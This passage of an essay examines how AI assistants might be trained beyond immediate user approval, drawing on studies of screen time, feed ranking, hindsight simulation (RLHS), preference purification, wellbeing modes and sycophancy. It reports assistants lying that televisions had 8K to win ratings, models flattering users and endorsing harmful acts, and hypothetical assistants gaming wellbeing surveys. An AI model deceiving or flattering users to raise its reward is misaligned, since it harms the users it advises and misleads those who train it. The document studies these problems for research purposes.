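The second treatment tested for habit. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three after that. Participants had predicted this persistence quite accurately. If they had taken it fully into account, they would have started cutting down as soon as they heard about the coming payments, but they hardly did. They had the relevant information and mostly didn't act on it,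 which supports Harsanyi's decision to require careful reasoning and the right state of mind as well as facts.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes saved by the limits because they assumed that each lapse also strengthens the habit. The estimate also depends on other assumptions, such as a straight-line relation between the cost of using the apps and how much people use them. Participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, which probably increased the effect. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, which summarises a June 2026 policy brief by the same three economists, puts the share at about one-third, but that figure comes from the same experiment.

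Even if 31% is right, people would still have spent most of that time on these apps without their self-control problems. Their behaviour was a fair guide to what they wanted, though it greatly overstated how much they wanted to use the apps. The group that earned payments reported better concentration and less distraction, but no statistically significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. That result is compatible with the view that assistants should satisfy reflective preferences, but it fits less well with the expectation that people will feel better once they get what they want on reflection.

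### What people say they want to see

Researchers can also ask people about content one item at a time, away from the feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

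Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement, and the company's experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the platform. In the audit, people rated its selections slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political selections lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it selected were also angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

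So engagement was a reasonable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets, where the algorithm amplified anger most. The researchers compared tweets the algorithm chose with tweets from accounts the same person followed, so the effect can't be explained simply by angry people following angry accounts.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. These timelines were happier, less angry and less partisan. The gain in civility came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets by their opponents and less hostility towards their own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level.

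Following people's stated preferences therefore also caused harm, much of it to people who weren't surveyed. The woman might similarly say, calmly, that she likes an assistant that takes her side against her brother. She may be less angry if she is asked away from the quarrel, but she won't have learned anything about him.

The researchers partly solved this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents, which greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side. However, somebody had to decide that civility mattered, so this version no longer ranked tweets by users' preferences alone. The experiment also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The sample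 was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and the audit measured reactions at a single moment, so it can't show how a year of either timeline would affect people.

### Training on hindsight

Her brother's reply gives the woman information that no midnight survey could. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to bring this kind of knowledge into training with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), which shows evaluators what might follow from an answer before they rate it.

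An immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, so an assistant can raise it either by giving good advice or by making her too optimistic. False optimism does not raise a rating given by an evaluator who already knows the outcome.

The researchers tested this on assistants that helped people choose products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer wanted a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it because only the assistant could see the specifications. The customer then bought one of three products or none of them. A language model simulated the result, for instance that the new television turned out not to have 8K. An evaluator who knew the outcomes compared two such episodes and chose the better one. The researchers then trained the assistant on about 10,000 comparisons per task with the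 usual preference methods.

Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and did the evaluating, so no human gave any of the training feedback. The assistants were two much smaller Llama models.

The researchers also scored how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scored 0.8.

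An assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' real score fell to −0.71. In the 8K television example, it claimed that two of the three sets had 8K when none did. An assistant trained with limited hindsight told the truth in that example. Its average satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the real score rose to 0.18. Both the customers and their satisfaction were simulated.

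In a further test, 200 people shopped in ten scenarios with pre-written answers from one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers said whether they would keep the product.

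| | Immediate-feedback version | Hindsight version |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that looked only at approval would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is direct evidence from people that approval at the end of a conversation can fail to reflect a large difference in how well an assistant served them.

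The evidence also comes from an easy case, because the experimenters told participants what they needed and whether a television has 8K is a matter of fact. Participants who bought nothing also got no further information. If the assistant had wrongly put someone off a suitable television, that person would never have found out, and so would have had no reason to lower the assistant's rating in hindsight.

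The method also needs to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that when an evaluator sees only the first N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two assistants can't exceed

R × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

where R is the difference between the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and γ (gamma) is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the largest possible error is 9 if the evaluator sees nothing beyond the starting point, about 1.1 after 20 steps and below 0.05 after 50. For a shopper, most of what matters happens when the box arrives, but advice about a family quarrel needs a much longer view.

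To use this method for the woman's question, a developer would have to simulate her brother. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation are tolerable because they don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her about the outcome. They got reasonable results even when they replaced the large simulator with the small assistant's own model, though the real score was 0.12 instead of 0.18. But the simulation can still be inaccurate. If the simulated brothers are too forgiving, evaluators will see good outcomes after answer A, and the assistant will learn to recommend sending the message.

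Developers could avoid simulation by asking real users later, rather than relying on users to return to the chat and voice regret, as some Claude users do. Anderson and colleagues list reduced regret among the outcomes that a wellbeing mode might reward, but they warn that delayed feedback is sparse and noisy, so training tends to revert to whatever a company can measure immediately.

Real hindsight can also be wrong. Suppose sending an angry message, as answer A recommends, turns out badly 60% of the time, and waiting, as answer B recommends, turns out badly 30% of the time. Then 40% of the people who followed A will be pleased with it, and 30% of those who followed B will blame it for their bad luck. With enough ratings, these cases largely average out and B is still rated higher overall, as long as people are equally likely to reply whether things went well or badly.

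A harder problem is that the original answer can shape how she interprets the result. Answer A told her she had every reason to be angry. If her brother then stops speaking to her, she may take his silence as proof that he never meant to pay, and rate answer A highly a month later. More ratings won't correct this error if the same answer affects other users the same way. The theory behind RLHS also treats the user's underlying preferences as fixed, so it doesn't cover preference shift, in which conversations change what she wants.

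### Is there a consistent self to recover?

All of these methods assume that the woman really has a preference that her anger or ignorance conceals. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use "preference purification", a term borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, to mean treating people's inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what they would have chosen without those mistakes. They cite *Nudge*, in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as those that people would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This description is close to Harsanyi's definition of true preferences, and Infante and colleagues say it assumes the same inner rational agent that Sugden's book rejects.

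In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose either a mug or some money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who had just been given the mug and could sell it, valued it at $7.12. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't make either number correct, and a researcher who wanted to purify these preferences would have to pick one.

Their argument, which they restate in *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), has three parts. Psychologists can explain why choices vary with context, for example by showing what people paid attention to, without calling any one pattern of attention correct. Economists who purify preferences define errors as departures from correct reasoning, but they don't say what correct reasoning is or how it would produce a consistent ranking. And even perfect reasoning may leave some options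 unranked, so two people, or the same person on two different days, could reason without fault and choose differently.

Hausman offers the case of Joe, who buys cake in the cafeteria although he generally cares about his health and appearance. Joe deeply regrets his sugar binges, and Hausman thinks this regret shows what matters more to Joe. In Infante and colleagues' version, Joe gives weight to small pleasures and spontaneity when he is in the cafeteria. In front of the mirror, he gives more weight to his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he hadn't had enough money for cake in the cafeteria, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

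This applies to hindsight feedback. The woman might regret sending the message, but she might equally have regretted not sending it, so a developer who trains on regret has to decide which regret to measure.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman questions the criticisms one by one, including the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He also suggests that researchers could elicit preferences in settings free of bias. Infante and colleagues answer that nobody knows what such a setting would be. People may pick one of two options when choosing directly between them but put a higher price on the other when pricing each separately, and neither procedure is obviously biased.

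A more recent reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can purify someone's preferences without supposing that there is an ideal reasoner inside her. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it is less clear that it helps a developer, because there may be several ways to make the same attitudes fit together. For example, a student could consistently value the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12.

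Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, it seems safe to assume that customers want to pay less, even if a complicated tariff leads them to pay more. The television experiment was similar, because the requirement was fixed and the assistant could lie about whether a product met it. The woman's case is partly similar too. If she wants to send the message only because she thinks her brother is refusing to pay, when he is actually saving up, learning the truth may change her mind without anyone else deciding how to weigh pride against peace. A developer can train an assistant to find and correct such false beliefs without a theory of her true self.

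The rest of her case may have no hidden answer. But the objection gives no general reason to think that people always lack consistent preferences, and the screen-time experiment suggests that some people have them. Every day, whether they were bored, lonely or busy, participants could loosen their limits for the next day, and most kept them for weeks. Developers could look for the same stability by asking users to rate a piece of advice that evening, the next morning and a month later. If most of a user's ratings agree, there is a reflective preference to train on. If the woman approves of answer A every night and regrets it every morning, choosing the morning rating is the developer's own value judgement.

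## The view that assistants should aim at wellbeing or the duties of a role

A developer who has to choose between the woman's evening rating and her morning one could instead ask what a good adviser would have said to her, or which answer would leave her better off in a year. People who take either approach think preferences, even reflective ones, are useful evidence but the wrong target.

The two approaches can conflict. A doctor can treat a patient properly and the patient may still die. Similarly, one assistant might give the woman honest and considerate advice that ends in a rift with her brother, while another reconciles them by inventing an innocent reason for the unpaid loan. The first assistant did better by the standard of an adviser's duties, but the second may have done better if only her wellbeing counts.

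### What a preference leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend the approach based on duties. They start by arguing that a preference contains little information. Formally, it is an ordering of two options. It may reflect what someone would pick, what she enjoys or what she judges best overall, but it doesn't include her reasons. They call preference a "thin" concept, in contrast to "thick" ones such as honesty, health and humour, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it.

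The missing reasons matter when circumstances change. A developer who knows only that the woman preferred answer A cannot easily tell what she would want once her brother has apologised and she is writing to her mother instead. The developer could make a reasonable guess after learning that she was tired of always being the one who gives way.

Tan and colleagues suggest thinking of a decision as three steps. A person evaluates the options under several separate concepts, weighs those evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. The woman might think that sending the message would be good for her self-respect but unkind to her brother, and a thumbs-up would record only her final decision.

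Sometimes people can't weigh two options against each other. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A preference model can't represent this, because it gives every answer a single score. If two options have equal scores, any small improvement to one should make it the preferred option. But a person torn between those two countries would probably still be torn if the second one offered her another $100 a year.

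Tan and colleagues accept that a single score can work well for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. They object to using one for an assistant that helps someone across her whole life, because judging whether an answer followed her instructions is very different from judging whether it was good for her.

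They also think informed preferences solve only part of the problem, because people's values change for reasons other than learning new facts, such as taking up a new way of life or getting used to bad circumstances. The later values aren't necessarily better informed than the earlier ones, so somebody has to decide which an assistant should serve.

### The good assistant, and who defines it

Their alternative is to train an AI system to meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It may put her values ahead of her immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people. If an angry user wants to harm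 someone, it might try to dissuade her, and if she asks it to do the harm directly, it might refuse.

Tan and colleagues point out that companies already do some of this. When raters judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless, they are applying a standard, and their choices are evidence of what the standard requires. This accurately describes paid raters with written instructions, but it fits users' thumbs-up ratings much less well, since users can press the button for any reason.

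The harder problem is deciding whose standards to use. One traditional answer is to add up everybody's preferences. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person and the system itself obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Tan and colleagues doubt the assumptions because people's preferences have gaps and are hard to compare between people. They add that the preferences companies collect may not concern the right thing. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers would measure their enjoyment but leave out the copyright owners.

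Even ordinary RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences by a voting rule. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that this rule amounts to a Borda count, in which an option earns points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose 55 out of 100 raters rank answer A first, answer B second and a flat refusal last, while the other 45 rank B first, the refusal second and A last. With two points for first place and one for second, B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and the refusal gets 45. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the preference model will therefore score B highest, although a majority prefers A to B. Without the refusal in the data, A wins. Either result is defensible, but it is strange for the advice to depend on whether the data included a third answer that nobody ranked first.

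Tan and colleagues prefer standards that the people affected could agree to. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that moral principles should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Copyright holders might get a veto over the stories, for instance. Companies might also choose raters from among the people a harm would affect most, partly because those people know most about it. Unlike the other two views, this approach would give someone in the brother's position a say in how assistants help people write to him.

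The ideal is difficult to apply. Under it, an assistant should stay neutral about hard choices but may dissuade an angry user from acting "against their better nature". The woman's decision fits both descriptions. A developer has to judge whether her anger is a lapse or a fair response to years of excuses, and people who disagreed about answers A and B will disagree about that too.

Established professions have ways to work through such cases. Medical schools, licensing boards and courts have argued about a doctor's duties for generations. General-purpose assistants are only a few years old, and the same product may serve as both typist and confidant. Norms for the role may develop, but at present there is often no settled answer to what a good assistant would do.

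A defender of preferences could also object that this view still relies on preferences, since its standards rest on people's judgements. Tan and colleagues can reply that judging an answer honest is different from liking it, and that seems correct. A rater can enjoy answer A and still mark it as flattery. But raters will also disagree about how much comfort a good assistant should offer, so a company will face the voting problem again when it combines their verdicts.

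Tan and colleagues say society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. They think bargaining over norms is more realistic than building one system to maximise everyone's preferences, which no developer has much incentive to do. But bargaining works best between parties who can refuse a deal, and although the woman can at least cancel her subscription, her brother has nothing to withhold.

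### An opt-in mode for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues start from results rather than duties. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. The mode would be for emotional support and advice about life, and they would leave preference training as it is for coding, search and summaries. They answer the practical case for preference training as the default by allowing it to remain the default.

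They use "wellbeing" to mean how far a conversation supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over time, rather than their mood at the end of it. A woman in labour can be in severe pain and extremely happy, and a smoker can enjoy a cigarette but despise the habit. They don't choose between the philosophical theories of wellbeing, and argue only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide to wellbeing under any of them.

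They say that current training settles three design questions by default. One is the period over which to judge an answer. Training on approval judges it only up to the end of the turn, whereas a wellbeing mode would consider later regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals, and would assess whole series of conversations. Another is whose interests count. Training now aims at the current user's satisfaction. A wellbeing mode would still serve the user, but within limits that protect other people and the facts a society shares, and that prevent the assistant from agreeing with some groups of users more readily than others.

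Anderson and colleagues would let the user choose what role the assistant plays. A concierge would do what she asks and polish the message to her brother. A collaborator would think through with her what she wants the message to achieve. A coach would challenge her, perhaps by pointing out that the last paragraph seems designed to hurt. The coach would have to give a brief reason connected to her own goals, and she could overrule it or switch modes.

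The weakness is that she might choose the concierge when she needs the coach. Choosing in advance would help, and most people in the screen-time experiment were willing to set limits for later. The right role can also change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues cite press accounts of users who mentioned distress and lost sleep while the assistant carried on as an enthusiastic partner. They want systems to notice such patterns, including repeated requests for reassurance, then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and offer another mode before suggesting outside help.

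Some people think all this belongs in the product's settings and instructions, which are easier to change than training. Anderson and colleagues reply that settings will keep clashing with a model that has learned to seek approval, but they give no experiment that tests this. Instructions can change an assistant's manner. In January 2026, according to its release notes, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every chat. It may be much harder to use instructions to make an assistant hold firm against a user who asks for the same reassurance every night for three weeks.

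Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) take up the same theme in *Positive Alignment*, which is about AI for human flourishing. The team includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though their involvement doesn't commit their employers to anything. Anderson and colleagues describe their proposal as complementary to *Positive Alignment*.

### Which reply deserves the credit

A thumbs-up comes seconds after the answer it rewards. If training instead rewards the assistant for a better relationship next spring, it is hard to work out what earned the reward, because the assistant may have given 200 replies in the meantime and the brother may have found a job. Researchers call this difficulty the credit-assignment problem.

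The delayed evidence is much weaker than raters' preferences, as an invented example shows. Suppose a new version of an assistant improves users' wellbeing a month later by a twentieth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need follow-up answers from about 6,300 people for each version. It would need about 50 comparisons to detect that 70% of raters prefer one answer to another. The larger study would also show only that one version was better on average, not which of its replies caused the improvement.

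Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could help, which require very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user live with uncertainty, invites her to see another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. A grader could apply this test immediately, and Answer B would do well on it. But researchers would first have to check that these features are associated with better outcomes. Otherwise the assistant might learn to ask "How might he see it?" in every conversation, including one with a woman whose brother had stolen from her.

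A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. Engineers can then reward each reply for changing the prediction:

reward for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

Suppose the predictor gives the woman a 0.50 chance of having no regrets when she starts typing. The figure rises to 0.60 when the assistant asks what she hopes for, falls to 0.45 when it calls her brother a parasite, and rises to 0.65 when it suggests waiting a night. The rewards for those replies are 0.10, −0.15 and 0.20. A month later she reports no regrets, which counts as 1, so the final reply gets the remaining 0.35.

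The total is 0.50, which is the real outcome minus the opening prediction. The assistant can't increase it by inflating the prediction halfway through, because any reward gained that way is cancelled when the real outcome arrives. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999 that Anderson and colleagues favour. It stops working if the company stops collecting real outcomes and rewards the predictions alone. It also doesn't determine which outcomes deserve a reward, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge.

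The signal that is hardest to collect comes from comparing whole series of conversations by how they ended. Anderson and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable to say once. If the assistant says it for weeks, the user may take longer to look at the situation honestly, and ratings of single replies won't reflect that. The company can compare this user's experience with that of someone who reached clarity sooner, without working out how much each reply contributed. However, it has to wait for the outcomes, unless it simulates them as Liang and colleagues did.

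Waiting for a year of follow-up data is awkward when models change so fast. OpenAI updated ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, and by 28 May it was revising GPT-5.5 Instant. The data would describe an assistant that users no longer had, although developers could still use the data to train later ones.

Anderson and colleagues would train on outcomes, but they would also treat truthfulness, support and the user's control over her own decisions as separate targets, and set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. Those limits would stop their assistant from inventing an excuse for the brother, so in practice their approach needs some of the duties that Tan and colleagues make central.

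### Consent and privacy

The most common objection to a wellbeing target is that it is paternalistic, because a company would impose its own idea of a good life on people who want something else. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be free to ignore it. A woman who has chosen the coach mode has asked for disagreement, as she might by hiring a personal trainer, and she can still send the message.

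This deals with disagreement she can see, but does less about what the assistant leaves out. If training rewarded the coach for encouraging reconciliation, it may never mention that she could stop speaking to her brother, and she can't overrule it about an option it never raised. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for and to publish how often it endorses or challenges users, which would let outsiders look for such a slant. They also want providers to audit the defaults and labels that might steer people's choices.

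Privacy is a separate difficulty. To learn how the quarrel turned out, a company has to contact the woman again and link her answer to what the assistant told her. To notice lost sleep or growing dependence, it has to track her conversations for weeks. Those records may also include her brother's unemployment, which he never agreed to share.

Anderson and colleagues agree that collection of wellbeing data should be voluntary and minimal. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, and that this can also shape people's lives over time without anyone auditing the effect. Current practice deserves scrutiny for that reason, but a log of how often someone opens an app is much less intimate than her answers about whether her life is going well. A company as large as OpenAI could easily find enough volunteers, but they may differ from the people whom an assistant harms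 most.

### Who picks the scale, and whether training would spoil it

Somebody also has to choose what to ask them. Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires for studies. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people how far they agree with five general statements about their lives, so it leaves the standard of a good life to them. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and is closer to an objective list. (Engagement here means absorption in what one is doing, not use of a product.)

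The two questionnaires can give different results. If the woman cuts off her brother and feels relieved, her life satisfaction may rise while her score for relationships falls. Companies that trained on different questionnaires would therefore favour different assistants, and most users would never know why. Anderson and colleagues would also measure outcomes specific to the decision, which would partly solve this problem. The assistant could ask the woman at the start whether she mainly wants the money, an apology or her brother at the wedding, and she could later report in a survey whether she got it. That way she would set the standard herself, at least for that conversation.

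A questionnaire may also stop measuring wellbeing properly once a company trains an assistant on it. One statement on the Satisfaction with Life Scale is that the person's life is close to her ideal, and an assistant could raise her score on it by talking her out of her ambitions. Another is that she would change almost nothing if she could live her life over. She will find this easy to agree with if her assistant has spent a year telling her she was right about everybody, so a company that adopted the scale to discourage flattery could end up rewarding it.

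The average score can rise even when nobody's answers change. Imagine 1,000 users, half of whom score 20 and half 30, for an average of 25. If 200 of the users who score 20 stop replying to surveys, the average rises to 26.25. An assistant that drove away its most dissatisfied users would look like an improvement.

Anderson and colleagues' paper is a proposal, with no trained model on which to test these predictions about what could go wrong. They recommend using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. That is sensible, but a scale that works well for people in general may work badly for people whose assistant was trained on it. A company could guard against this by keeping some measures out of training. If users reported less regret after the company trained on those reports, but their life satisfaction and their families' opinions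 didn't improve, the assistant would probably have learned to influence the reports.

### What developers write, and what their models do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how their assistants should behave, and use these descriptions in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) describes the company's assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rules at the top, but even hints from context can override the guidelines at the bottom. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at the bottom to avoid being paternalistic.

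The rule on emotional reliance is an exception because it is at the top. OpenAI says the rule's examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. In the same update, OpenAI extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and asked models to acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. This is close to Anderson and colleagues' distinction between support and agreement. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and what kinds of relationship they may have with teenagers.

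*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and character Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic says it explains its reasons at length because it thinks this is more likely to cultivate good values during training. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, describes a shared ethics in which people like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic". She also says that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring about them, if it isn't harsh.

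OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same thing on flattery. In an early 2025 revision of its Model Spec, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI says its models should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise. The companies differ more over how far an assistant should act on its own concern for people. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", and that it wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. Anthropic is trying to give Claude good values of its own.

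The difference for the woman might be why an assistant warns her and when it stops. Under OpenAI's approach, roughly, it warns her because a default calls for it, and she can tell it not to. Under Anthropic's, it warns her because it has learned to care about her wellbeing, and it has to judge when a second warning becomes nagging. OpenAI's approach makes the assistant's behaviour easier for her to predict and change. Anthropic's may work better in situations no rule anticipated, but she has to trust the model's judgement. The approaches overlap somewhat, since OpenAI also wants models to follow the intent behind instructions and Anthropic also expects Claude to comply with company guidelines.

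The companies wrote both documents, so neither is the negotiated standard that Tan and colleagues want. OpenAI made some changes in September 2025 in response to public input, but it decided which suggestions to accept.

A written aim is also poor evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI announced that its assistant should be a firm sounding board, and a couple of months later, in April 2025, it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it then withdrew. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's answers may not always live up to its constitution. In a post about users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it tests Claude for sycophancy and tests how it responds in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

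OpenAI has published a broader test of its own models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
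| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, although Guo and Wolfe say some of it is to be expected because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. The small differences between recent models mean little, since sampling error alone is nearly three percentage points either way. The model that scored highest was also the grader, but the researchers checked its use of the scoring guides against human labels on sample answers, which gives some protection against favouritism.

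The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, all of them short, everyday exchanges and none designed to trip the model up. This makes it weakest where personal advice is riskiest, since a model could pass every conversation and still give in to someone who has asked for reassurance on forty evenings. The test also measures whether answers follow OpenAI's rules, and nobody asked users later how things had turned out.

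## Whether users fare better with the answers they approve of

The three views would be much easier to judge if companies knew what happened to people after the conversation ended. If the woman and others like her generally do worse with answer A, which they prefer at the time, training on approval harms the people who give it.

Ratings can predict outcomes and still mislead a developer. Here is an invented example, with the same number of conversations in each row:

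| Quarrel | Answer | Thumbs-up | Ends well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A | 90% | 80% |
| Minor | B | 80% | 90% |
| Serious | A | 60% | 20% |
| Serious | B | 40% | 40% |

If approval and outcome are unrelated within each row, 64% of the conversations with a thumbs-up end well, against 45% of the others. The ratings predict outcomes here only because users with minor quarrels are more likely both to approve of the answer and to see the quarrel end well. A company that looked only at those two figures would therefore be wrong to conclude that its users know what is good for them. In both kinds of quarrel, answer A gets more approval and leads to fewer good endings. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, so it would favour A.

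To learn anything useful for training, researchers have to compare different answers to similar problems, ideally by assigning the answers at random, and wait long enough to see how users fare. Hardly any study has done both.

### Results that users can check

Approval should be most reliable when users can see whether an answer worked before they rate it. A programmer who asks for help with a bug can run the new code first, so her rating partly reflects the outcome. Someone who asks for a train time usually rates the answer before getting to the station and finding out whether it was right.

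However, this works only if she checks the result before she rates the answer, which the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment couldn't do. The same problem can arise with code, since a program that runs perfectly when the programmer approves it may expose customers' passwords months later.

Financial advice falls in between, since money is easy to count but takes decades to build up. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulation of people who follow AI financial advice. Most of the simulated users over 30 accumulated meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Around 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. The assistant also mentioned liquidity, or how easily someone can get at their money, in 83% of its answers, although only 6% of users had brought it up.

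This counts in favour of AI advice, because many people would probably be better off if they followed it. The comparison with real savings exaggerates the benefit, though, because simulated users follow the advice for decades, while real users lose interest, get divorced or make expensive purchases. The result is also about the quality of the advice, so it doesn't show whether users would give the best advice the highest ratings.

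### Flattery in real quarrels

For personal advice, the strongest experimental evidence concerns quarrels much like the woman's. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI models take the user's side. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of prompts. These were 3,027 requests for advice; 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, in all of which readers had decided that the poster had; and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

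A language model then judged whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The AI models did so 48% more often, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, since the researchers' chart gives each model's difference from the human rate. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases, although the readers had sided with none of them. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

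The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which somebody hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

These percentages cover only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly criticised the user. For a typical model, that was about 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice. Some of the models are also old now. Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining across generations of its own models, though it hasn't disappeared.

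Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit's readers had blamed the person asking. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with one of two models. One endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did, and the other was more critical. The researchers assigned the models at random, so the differences below are effects of the model:

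| Real quarrels, on seven-point scales | Effect of the sycophantic model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
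| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

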